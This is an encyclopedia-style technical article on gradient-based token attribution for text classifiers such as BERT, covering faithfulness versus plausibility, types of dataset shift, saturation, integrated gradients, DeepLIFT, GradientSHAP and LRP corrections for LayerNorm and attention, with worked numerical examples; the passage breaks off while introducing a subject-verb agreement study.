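# Gradient-based token attribution and its faithfulness under distribution shift

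## Token importance, faithfulness and changing data

Gradient-based token attribution is a family of methods for explaining the predictions of neural networks that process text. These methods give each word or word fragment in an input an attribution score, a number that expresses how important it was to a particular prediction. Software usually shows the scores as a heat map over the text. Developers use these heat maps to check whether a classifier depends on something it should not, and organisations use feature scores of this kind to give reasons for automated decisions. Both uses require the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Most tests of faithfulness have used text much like the model's training data, but a classifier in service also receives text from other sources and later periods. Any such difference between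 training data and data in use is called distribution shift.

### From a review to a score

Suppose a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative receives the review "A terrific cast, a dull plot, 4/10". The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. This review has eleven, since "4", "/" and "10" count separately. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers have adapted BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, to many classification tasks. In its base version, each embedding has 768 numbers.

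The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list of numbers at every position by mixing in information from the other positions, in proportions set by attention weights. The numbers at "dull" therefore come to depend on "plot" as well. The attention weights for each position lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The last layer produces a logit z, an unbounded number for the class in question, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−z) turns it into a probability. A logit of 2.2 for "negative" corresponds to a probability of 0.90.

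A gradient measures how sensitive that output is to small changes. If raising one of the 768 numbers in the embedding of "dull" by 0.001, with everything else fixed, raises the logit by 0.003, the slope for that number is 3. The gradient of the logit with respect to the embedding is the list of all 768 slopes, and one backward pass through the network computes the slopes for every token. The same procedure gives a slope for each attention weight.

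There are several ways to turn a list of slopes into a score for a token. Gradient-times-input takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. The attention-weighted gradient multiplies an attention weight by the slope for that weight. Other methods use only the gradient's length. These methods can give opposite results. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four common methods to one sentence and one BERT sentiment classifier. The gradient's length gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, while gradient-times-input gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names would not know which score to believe. Such disagreement is widespread, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between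 two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, because each must choose what to measure a feature's contribution against. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect. A high score for "dull" credits that token with much of this logit. It does not establish what the classifier would output if someone rewrote the sentence, and it is not evidence of whether the film was good.

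### Faithful and merely plausible

Suppose the classifier labels the review negative almost entirely because of "4/10", but the heat map highlights "dull". That explanation is false, but most people would accept it at once because it is sensible.

Something similar happens with real classifiers. Some reviews in *IMDB*, a widely used collection of film reviews, include the reviewer's numerical rating in the text. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) describes a search for small edits that change a classifier's prediction. One edit produced a negative prediction although the edited review was still overwhelmingly positive. Among 902 reviews for which a very small edit was enough, the tokens edited more often than their frequency would predict included "4/10", "7/10" and "10/10". This suggests that the classifier may disregard the rest of a review when a rating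 is present. A developer who saw only "dull" highlighted would conclude that the classifier had learned to recognise criticism, and would be surprised by its predictions on reviews without ratings.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Most later work uses this distinction. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a highlight on "/" and "10" looks implausible but may be faithful. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for instance, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning.

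Asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking heat maps and would make better decisions, even though none of the heat maps reflected the model's reasoning.

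Faithfulness has to be tested indirectly. A heat map marks some tokens as more important than others, and an experimenter can check this by removing those tokens and observing the output. Such tests are proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that different proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be faithful everywhere. They call for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough, for a given model, task or kind of input, to be useful in practice.

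### How the data can change

Let X be a text and Y its correct label. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define dataset shift as any difference in the joint distribution of X and Y between training and use. They distinguish types of shift by which part of the distribution changes.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Other names |
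|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of texts | P(Y given X), the label that a given text deserves | population drift, virtual drift |
| Label shift | P(Y), the share of each label | P(X given Y), the way people write texts with that label | prior probability shift, target shift |
| Concept drift | P(Y given X), the label that a given text deserves | P(X), in strict definitions only | concept shift, real drift |

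A new word is a simple example of covariate shift. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, give the example of "covidiot", which appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic. The word is absent from earlier training data, but someone who labels a review containing it as negative is applying the same standard as before.

Suppose a shop changes its delivery firm and the share of negative reviews rises from 10% to 50%, while satisfied and dissatisfied customers each write as they did before. This is label shift. If "late" occurs in 20% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones, a review containing "late" was negative with probability 0.02/(0.02 + 0.045), or about 31%, before the change. Afterwards, the probability is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.025), or 80%. The word now predicts a negative review more strongly, although its meaning hasn't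 changed. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, make the general point that label shift also alters P(Y given X), even though what it means to be positive or negative stays the same.

Under concept drift, that meaning does change. *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (Hamilton, Clark and colleagues, 2016) traces how "terrific" went from strongly negative to nearly a synonym of "good" over 150 years of English. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) also lists "fantastic" and "fabulous" among words known to have turned positive. The labelling rule can change too. González and colleagues worked with Amazon product reviews, where the number of stars above which a review counts as positive is a choice. Raising that threshold from 2.5 to 3.5 stars turns every three-star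 review from positive to negative, even though its text stays the same.

Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y given X), which other definitions hold constant. Zhao and colleagues use "temporal concept drift" for change between periods in general, including new words and topics as well as changed meanings.

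A new domain or a later date can cause any of the types of shift in the table, and real changes usually mix several types. In the Amazon data, 9.3% of book reviews and 19.3% of electronics reviews have one star, so a classifier moved from books to electronics will be given a larger share of complaints as well as a different vocabulary. The sentiment of a word also differs between communities. Hamilton and colleagues found that "soft" has a very different sentiment in an online sports forum than among collectors of toy animals.

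Word meanings change more slowly over time than they do between domains. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that more than 5% of sentiment-bearing English words reversed their polarity over 150 years. Their estimate leaves out smaller changes, and slang may well change faster. Still, it suggests that over the few years a classifier stays in service, new words, new topics and changed label shares matter more than reversed meanings. Changes over time are also harder to date, because using a book classifier on electronics is a deliberate decision made at a known time, while language changes without anyone deciding that it should. An experiment that compares two domains within the same years therefore gives only indirect evidence about the effects of time.

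### Three questions about explanations and change

Suppose that a company trains model A on reviews written up to 2024, and later trains model B on newer ones. Whether explanations "survive" the change can then mean three things:

- (a) Model A is still in service, and someone computes a fresh explanation for a review written in 2026. Is the explanation faithful to model A?
- (b) Someone explains the same review with model A and again with model B. How similar are the two sets of scores?
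- (c) Model B has replaced model A, but an explanation from model A is still on file. Does it describe model B?

The similarity in question (b) is explanation stability. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) use "stability" only when the model changes, and "robustness" when the model is fixed and only the input varies. The usual attribution methods handle one model at a time, so comparing two models takes an extra step. *Delta-Audit* (2025) proposes subtracting one model's scores from the other's.

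A method can be stable without being faithful. One that always highlighted adjectives would be perfectly stable, but wrong about any model that relied on ratings. Low stability is not necessarily a fault, because faithful scores ought to change if the company strips the ratings from model B's training data. It is harder to interpret a change in the scores when the predictions stay the same. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, the explanation method is at fault. They take no position on whether the assumption is true. It is hard to accept when predictions have been compared only on a finite test set, because a model that uses "4/10" and a model that uses "dull" will agree on every review that contains both.

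Question (c) matters most to people who act on an explanation. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, a lender tells a rejected applicant that low income was the main reason. The applicant finds a better-paid job, but by then the model has been updated and gives most weight to the credit score. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2022) show in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* that if a method's scores and a baseline value add up to the model's output, then the baseline or at least one score must change when the output for the same input changes. The proof does not cover gradient-times-input scores, which do not add up in this way in general.

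*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) examined a fraud detector on payment records, where statistical tests found covariate shift but no detectable concept drift. It measured faithfulness by how much the detector's score changed when the five most important features of a record were replaced with typical values from the training period. For a fixed detector with fresh explanations, this effect was 9.1% smaller in the last of four later periods than in the first. Explanations from the old detector, tested on retrained ones, had 72 to 77% of the effect of fresh explanations, with no downward trend. The study used tabular data and an explanation method without gradients, so it provides little evidence about text classifiers. The 9.1% fall in the raw effect could also partly reflect a detector that had become less sensitive to any replacement, since the study did not compare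 the effect with that of replacing randomly chosen features in each period.

### Why a fresh explanation can still be wrong

Question (a) is nontrivial even though the model has not changed and the method computes a new gradient for every input. A gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input, and how well it summarises the model's use of a token depends on the shape of the function there.

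Gradient-times-input can be accurate for one input and badly wrong for another, even when the model stays the same. For example, suppose a model takes a single number x and outputs x up to 1, then stays at 1 for anything larger. At x = 0.5 the slope is 1 and the score is 0.5, which is exactly how much the output would fall if x were set to zero. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the score is also 0, although setting x to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

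If the training data lie mostly around 0.5 and later data around 2, the explanations get worse on average even though the model hasn't changed. If the data move the other way, they get better. A text classifier receives an unfamiliar word such as "covidiot" as a sequence of fragments whose embeddings were learned from other words, and training has done little to determine how the model behaves near that combination. Jacovi and Goldberg allow for such differences by proposing to grade faithfulness separately for different regions of the input space. We can't tell from theory alone whether average faithfulness will rise or fall on newer text. Zhao and colleagues examined this by testing fixed BERT classifiers on reviews, news and fact-checking data from the training period and from after it.

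## Computing gradient-times-input scores

To compute gradient-times-input scores, the software runs the classifier on the text, selects one output to explain, such as the logit for "negative", and obtains the slopes from one backward pass. For each token it multiplies the numbers in the embedding by their slopes and adds up the products. Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. If the embedding of "dull" were (0.5, −1.0, 0.2) and its gradient (2.0, −0.4, 1.0), its score would be 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.6. In general, if xᵢ is the embedding of token i and gᵢ(x) is the gradient of the output f with respect to that embedding, then

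scoreᵢ = xᵢ · gᵢ(x).

A positive score marks the token as evidence for the class and a negative score as evidence against it. Finally, the software merges the scores of fragments that belong to the same word.

### What the product estimates

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, derived the product while looking for the most relevant sentences in film reviews. They wanted one number per word, but the gradient for an embedding is a list of numbers. A network looks up an embedding by multiplying its embedding table by a list with a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Lowering that 1 shrinks the whole embedding in proportion. By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to the 1 is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is a single number. In the example, lowering the 1 to 0.99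 would reduce the logit by about 0.016.

Extending that slope from 1 to 0 estimates how much the logit would fall if the embedding of "dull" were all zeros. The estimate is exact for a linear model. Suppose f(x) = w₁·x₁ + … + wₙ·xₙ. The gradient for token i is wᵢ everywhere, so its score is wᵢ·xᵢ, which is exactly how much f falls when xᵢ becomes zero. The scores add up to f(x). If the model also adds a constant bias b to the output, each score is still the exact effect of zeroing that token, but the scores add up to f(x) − b.

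For any other smooth model the score is only the first term of a Taylor series:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) = scoreᵢ − ½ xᵢᵀHᵢxᵢ + …

Here Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives for that embedding, which describes how quickly the slopes change. With f(x) = x² at x = 3, the slope is 6 and the score is 18, although setting x to zero lowers f by only 9. Interactions between tokens cause a different problem. If f = x₁x₂ and both inputs are 1, each input gets a score of 1. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing that input alone, but the scores add up to 2 while the output is 1.

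Occlusion measures the effect directly, rather than estimating it, by setting one embedding to zero at a time and rerunning the model. A 300-token review then needs 300 extra forward passes, while gradient-times-input needs only one backward pass.

Both methods compare the text with an embedding of zeros, which is not the embedding of any word. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defend this choice because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance. The argument is weaker for new vocabulary, because a fragment that never occurred in the training data may have a long embedding even if it is unimportant to the task.

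### Logit or probability

The user first chooses which class to explain. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) describes the correct class as the usual target, but new data often have no labels yet. Zhao and colleagues used the predicted class. In a binary classifier with a single logit, switching classes reverses the sign of every score, so scores for the correct class and the predicted class have opposite signs whenever the classifier is wrong.

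The user must also choose whether to differentiate the logit or the probability. Using the probability multiplies every token's score by the slope of the sigmoid function, p(1 − p), because of the chain rule. This slope is about 0.018 at a logit of 4 (p = 0.982) and 0.235 at a logit of 0.5 (p = 0.622), about 13 times as large. If "dull" adds 0.5 to the logit in both cases, its probability-based score is 0.009 in the more confident prediction and 0.12 in the less confident one.

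If newer reviews make a classifier less confident, probability-based scores can grow about 13-fold even though each word still adds the same amount to the logit. Logit-based scores avoid this problem. With probability-based scores, a monthly chart of averages would show a steep rise, and many more words would pass a fixed threshold for "important" words. The ranking within each review would stay the same, because every token's score is multiplied by the same factor.

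With several classes, the ranking can change too. Such classifiers usually compute one logit per class and convert the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between them. A token that raises every logit equally therefore has a positive score for each logit but no effect on any probability. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) suggest subtracting a token's mean score across all classes from its score for each class. If a token scores 3 for "sports" and 1 for each of three other news topics, the mean is 1.5 and the corrected score for "sports" is 1.5.

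### Sensitivity or contribution

The length, or norm, of the gradient shows how strongly the output would react to a small change in the embedding, but not how much the embedding itself contributes. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments whose value after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar in the second investment adds almost ten times as much as one in the first. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, they contribute $105,000 and $10,000. The second investment therefore ranks higher by gradient, but the first ranks higher by product. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient shows where to put the next dollar and the product shows where the capital came from. In the same way, "eastwood" could have the largest gradient in its sentence and the lowest product.

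Implementations of gradient-times-input also differ in how they combine the products of an embedding's entries and their slopes into one score. Some add the products and others take their norm, which can reverse the ranking of tokens. If the products are (3, −3) for one token and (1, 1) for another, the sums are 0 and 2, but the norms are 4.2 and 1.4. Averaging the products gives the same ranking as summing them because all embeddings have the same number of entries. According to *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), the norm and the average are the two most common choices, and *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) reports results for both under the same method name. Only the sum estimates the effect of setting the embedding to zero, as derived above.

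A norm also loses the sign. Denil and colleagues discarded it deliberately by taking the absolute value of the product, because they wanted to find the words that need the smallest change to affect the output most. If "terrific" scores −1.2 for the "negative" class and "dull" scores 1.0, ranking by absolute value puts "terrific" first, while ranking by signed score puts it last. The absolute ranking is useful for finding which words the classifier reacts to, but misleading as a list of reasons for the prediction.

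### Positions and fragments

BERT adds a word embedding, a position embedding and a segment embedding, then normalises the sum before it enters the first layer. The three embeddings have the same gradient because they are added before normalisation, but the dot product depends on which vector the software multiplies by that gradient. If the word embedding gives 0.8 and the position embedding −0.3, the score is 0.8 for the word alone and 0.5 for the two together. The derivation by Denil and colleagues supports using the word embedding alone, because the position stays the same when a word changes. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) uses the vectors that include position. Either choice is defensible, but the two sets of scores are not comparable.

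A word split into fragments also needs a rule for combining their scores. Suppose the software splits "covidiot" into three fragments with scores of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3. The sum is 0.6, the average 0.2 and the maximum 0.4. Summing follows from the linear estimate, because the estimated effect of zeroing all three embeddings at once is the sum of the separate estimates. Averaging puts words with many fragments at a disadvantage, and new words tend to have more fragments than familiar ones. With averaging, new words may therefore look unimportant only because of how the software split them.

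### Saturation

An output is saturated when further evidence no longer changes it. Consider the model

y = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.1x₃,

with all three inputs equal to 1. One can think of x₁ as "dull", x₂ as "4/10" and x₃ as a word with a small effect of its own. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 2, well into the flat part of the function, so the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are 0. The scores are 0, 0 and 0.1. The output is 1.1, and removing x₁ and x₂ together would reduce it by 1.0, yet the highest score goes to x₃.

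Each zero correctly describes the effect of removing one word. Removing "dull" alone changes nothing because "4/10" keeps the output at its maximum, and vice versa. Occlusion, which exactly measures the effect of removing one token at a time, also gives 0, 0 and 0.1, so using it instead of the gradient would not help. The scores are wrong when read as the importance of a group of words. With x₁ = x₂ = 0.4, the same model gives scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which are exact even for groups. The quality of the scores therefore depends on how many redundant clues a review contains.

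When the sigmoid at the output flattens, it shrinks all scores in a text by the same factor, but a saturated unit inside the network can remove some tokens from the ranking and leave others untouched.

Shrikumar and colleagues also describe the opposite error. Many networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Suppose a ReLU's input is x − 10, so it outputs 0 until x exceeds 10 and x − 10 after that. At x = 10.01 the output is 0.01, but the slope is 1, so the score is 1 × 10.01 = 10.01, which overstates the effect of x about a thousandfold.

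### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. The method starts from a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the actual text. It averages the gradients along the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα.

In the example, all three inputs equal α along the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The slope for x₁ is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.5. The scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to the output of 1.1.

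Integrated gradients scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. Over a small step along the line from b to x, the change in f is the sum of each token's slope times its movement, so adding up all the steps makes the sum of the scores equal the total change in f. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) shows that, in the Taylor series, integrated gradients credits a token with its own second-order term and half of each second-order term it shares with another token. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), each input therefore scores ½, which corrects the score of 1 that gradient-times-input gives.

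Software approximates the integral in integrated gradients with a sum over a finite number of steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise checking that the scores add up to about that total and using more steps if they don't. Captum, a widely used library of explanation methods, defaults to 50 steps from a baseline of zeros. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) used 25 to save time. With a single step from a zero baseline and the gradient evaluated at the text itself, the method is identical to gradient-times-input.

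Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how the method divides it among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey show this with f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores from (½, ½) to (0, 1), because now only x₂ differs from the baseline. They also note that a straight line from zero can pass through regions far from any training data, where training has not constrained the slopes. The explanation for an ordinary review can therefore depend on how the model behaves on inputs that no one would write.

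Using probabilities causes more problems in path-based attribution than in gradient-times-input, because the factor p(1 − p) varies along the path. This variation weights some steps more than others and can change the ranking.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies a list of reasonable requirements. Others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaced those claims with four narrower results. Researchers continue to modify the baseline, the path and the weighting of the gradients, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) includes an overview of these changes.

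### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids the many steps. It runs the network once on the text and once on a baseline, and records how much the input and output of every unit differ between the two runs. Its backward pass resembles ordinary backpropagation, except that at each nonlinear unit it replaces the slope with

multiplier = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input).

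This is the Rescale rule. In the example, the input to min(1, x₁ + x₂) rises from 0 to 2 and its output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is ½. The scores are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. For the unit that starts at 10, the multiplier at x = 10.01 is 0.01/10.01, so the score is 0.01, which is correct.

DeepLIFT scores should also add up to the change in the output, which is another reason to explain the logit rather than the probability. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a sigmoid with logit x₁ + x₂ and a baseline of zero. If x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and x₁ gets a score of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the probability rises by the same amount, but each input gets a score of only 0.25. The score of x₁ therefore halves even though its contribution to the logit has doubled.

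The Rescale rule can also miss an input's contribution. For min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, it gives all the credit to the smaller input, as do integrated gradients and gradient-times-input. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative influences separately and divides the credit equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks whose outputs are the same for every input, so two training runs could produce the same function but different explanations.

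Multiplication between activations is the most serious difficulty in applying DeepLIFT to BERT. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT scores no longer sum to the change in the model's output from the baseline when a network multiplies activations by each other, as BERT's attention layers do. Sarpong and Commey therefore claim a close relation between the Rescale rule and integrated gradients only for networks without attention.

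### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP replaces the single baseline with many. Its name refers to Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which one could add the features. The method draws a baseline b at random from a collection, picks a random point on the line from b to the text, and computes one gradient there. The score is the average over such draws:

scoreᵢ = E[(xᵢ − bᵢ) · gᵢ(b + α(x − b))], with α uniform between 0 and 1.

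*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduces this average as "expected gradients", an extension of integrated gradients with fewer settings to choose. The exact average is complete, meaning the scores add up to f(x) minus the mean output for the baselines, but an estimate from a small sample may not be. Captum makes five draws by default and adds random noise to the input in each.

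Five draws can be too few. In the saturated example with a baseline of zeros and no added noise, each draw is equally likely to land in the flat half of the path, where x₁ gets 0, or in the steep half, where it gets 1. All five land in the flat half with probability 1/32, so in about 3% of runs x₁ and x₂ score 0 and rank below x₃, as they do with gradient-times-input.

The scores also depend on which texts are used as baselines. If an organisation replaces old baseline texts with newer ones and their mean logit rises from 0.2 to 0.9, each review's scores must add up to 0.7 less than before, even though neither the classifier nor the review has changed. To compare explanations from different periods, the organisation should keep the baselines fixed.

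| Method | Scores for x₁, x₂, x₃ in the saturated example | Baseline | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0, 0, 0.1 | zero, one token at a time | one forward pass per token, plus one |
| Gradient-times-input | 0, 0, 0.1 | zero, implicitly | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | chosen by the user, often zero | typically 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
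| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | chosen by the user, often zero | two forward passes and one backward pass |
| GradientSHAP | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 on average | drawn from a collection | five forward and backward passes at Captum's default |

How much the repairs matter depends on how often real models saturate. On images of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as gradient-times-input, which suggests that saturation was rare there. Ancona and colleagues trained a very shallow classifier on *IMDB* reviews and found all the methods they compared equivalent, because the model was nearly linear. Bastings and colleagues planted label-revealing words in the training data and tested whether attribution methods could find them. Although BERT is far from linear, integrated gradients with a zero baseline found these words no more often than gradient-times-input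 did on that model, even with 1,000 steps. Saturation along the path from zero is therefore unlikely to be the main reason gradient-times-input performs poorly on BERT.

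## Known errors of gradient-times-input

If saturation is not the main source of error on BERT, attention and normalisation are more likely causes. Both operations occur in every layer of a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models. Ali and colleagues located the errors by checking where gradient-times-input scores stop adding up to the output.

### Conservation

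Attribution scores are conserved if they add up to the output they explain. For example, conserved token scores for a logit of 2.2 add up to 2.2. One can also compute gradient-times-input for any layer's inputs and outputs. If the input scores and output scores have the same sum at every layer, the token scores add up to the network's output.

Scaling a layer's inputs is a quick way to check whether the layer conserves the total score, because the sum of its input scores is the rate at which the model's output changes when all those inputs grow in the same proportion. If the inputs to a linear layer without a bias all grow by 1%, its outputs also grow by 1%, so the scores have the same sum on both sides of the layer. A layer whose outputs do not scale in proportion to its inputs breaks this conservation.

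Like completeness, conservation fixes only the sum of the scores, so it does not guarantee faithfulness. But if conservation breaks at an operation in the network, that shows the linear estimate handles that operation badly.

### LayerNorm

The normalisation step, LayerNorm, takes the list of numbers at one position, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(ε + Var).

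Var is the variance of the list, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every xᵢ grows by 1%, the standard deviation also grows by 1%, and the result hardly changes. The input scores must therefore add up to almost nothing. Ali and colleagues derive the fraction of the total that remains:

1 − Var/(ε + Var) = ε/(ε + Var).

When Var = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the scores before LayerNorm add up to about 0.00001 times the sum of the scores after it. For example, if the scores after LayerNorm add up to 4, the scores before it add up to about 0.00004.

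The individual scores change too. Suppose the list is (1, 1, −1, −1), which already has mean 0 and variance 1, so LayerNorm doesn't change it. The rest of the network multiplies the four numbers by 3, −1, −1 and −1 and adds the results. The contributions are 3, −1, 1 and 1, and the output is 4. Gradient-times-input computed before LayerNorm gives scores of 2, −2, 0 and 0. The gradients are correct, because raising the first number also raises the standard deviation that divides all four. But the last two numbers score 0 even though they contribute half of the output.

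The formula implies that multiplying the gradient by the sum of BERT's word, position and segment embeddings gives almost zero for every token, because that sum goes straight into a LayerNorm. Ali and colleagues do not discuss this consequence. Multiplying the gradient by the word embedding alone gives a score of ordinary size, but since the scores of the three embeddings nearly cancel, it is roughly the combined score of the position and segment embeddings with the sign reversed. Software that starts from the vectors after this first LayerNorm avoids the cancellation there, but not in later layers.

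### Attention heads

Each transformer layer has several attention heads, and each head has its own attention weights. The output of a head at position j is a weighted average of the token vectors,

yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ xᵢ,

where pᵢⱼ is the weight that position j gives to token i. To find the weights, the head computes a match score qᵢⱼ for each pair of positions and applies the softmax function. The match score is a product of two factors, one computed from token i and one from the token at position j.

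If all the token vectors grow by 1%, the average grows by 1%, which conserves the total. But both factors of each match score grow as well, so the match scores grow by about 2%, and weight moves towards the tokens that already had the highest ones. This second effect adds a term:

sum of input scores = sum of output scores + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ.

Covⱼ(q, x) is the covariance between match scores and token vectors, with the attention weights as probabilities. It is rarely zero, because the head computes the match scores from those same vectors.

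For example, if two tokens have values 2 and 0 and match scores 1.1 and 0, their attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the head outputs 1.5. The covariance between value and match score is 0.41, so the input scores add up to 1.5 + 2 × 0.41 = 2.32, about 55% more than the output. In another head the extra term can be negative. Some heads therefore count for too much in the explanation and others for too little, which can change the ranking of the tokens.

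Ali and colleagues also compared the output of whole models with the sum of the scores meant to explain it. For a transformer that classified images of handwritten digits, the two were almost anticorrelated, so the sum tended to be lower when the output was higher.

### Treating weights and scales as constants

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods from 2015, is designed to satisfy conservation. It works backwards from the output, and each unit divides the amount it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions in the forward pass. For example, if a unit added 3, −1, 1 and 1 to get 4, and it receives 8, it passes back 6, −2, 2 and 2. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version of LRP is equivalent to backpropagation with a modified gradient, so developers can often compute LRP scores with ordinary gradient software.

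Ali and colleagues correct gradient-times-input by computing the attention weights and the LayerNorm scale 1/√(ε + Var) as usual but treating them as constants during backpropagation. Both operations are then linear, and gradient-times-input on the modified network gives LRP scores. In the LayerNorm example, the scores become 3, −1, 1 and 1. In the attention example, the first token gets 1.5 and the second gets 0. Predictions stay the same, and the method takes 0.012 seconds per text instead of 0.017 because the backward pass has less to compute. Small gaps between the sum of the scores and the output remain, probably because the biases in linear layers absorb part of the total.

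Ali and colleagues measured the gain in two ways. In the activation test, they replaced every token with an "unknown" token, restored the original tokens from the highest score to the lowest, and recorded the average probability of the correct class along the way. In the pruning test, they removed tokens in order of increasing absolute score and recorded the squared change in the logits.

| Scores | Activation, SST-2 (higher is better) | Activation, *IMDB* | Pruning, SST-2 (lower is better) | Pruning, *IMDB* |
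|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 | 3.97 | 2.16 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
| Constant LayerNorm scale | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

Most of the gain came from the change to LayerNorm. Holding only the attention weights constant slightly lowered the activation result on *IMDB*. With both changes, activation improved on all seven text datasets, by between 0.019 on *IMDB* and 0.098 on a set of tweets labelled by emotion. The SST-2 model was fairly weak, with an accuracy of 81.3%, compared with 93.1% for the BERT model that Bastings and colleagues trained on the same task. The gain may therefore be larger or smaller on stronger classifiers.

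This repair, which treats attention weights as constants, gives no credit to a token that affects the prediction only by directing attention to other tokens. A later variant, AttnLRP, splits the credit for each product of attention weight and token vector equally between the two, then traces the weight's half back to the tokens that determined it. Its rule for the softmax function does not conserve total credit exactly. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of errors by large language models, still uses AttnLRP because it is more faithful.

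Position embeddings can also receive part of the total attribution. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a model adds position embeddings at the input, as BERT does, the scores are conserved only if they include the position embeddings' share. If a developer applies the repair but scores only the word embeddings, the scores still won't add up to the total.

### Finding the subject of a verb

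In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on subject-verb agreement. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. They had six language models choose between the singular and plural verb in about 29,000 natural sentences, and used each method to attribute the difference between the two logits to the input tokens. For each correct choice, they checked whether the subject was among the two tokens with the highest scores.

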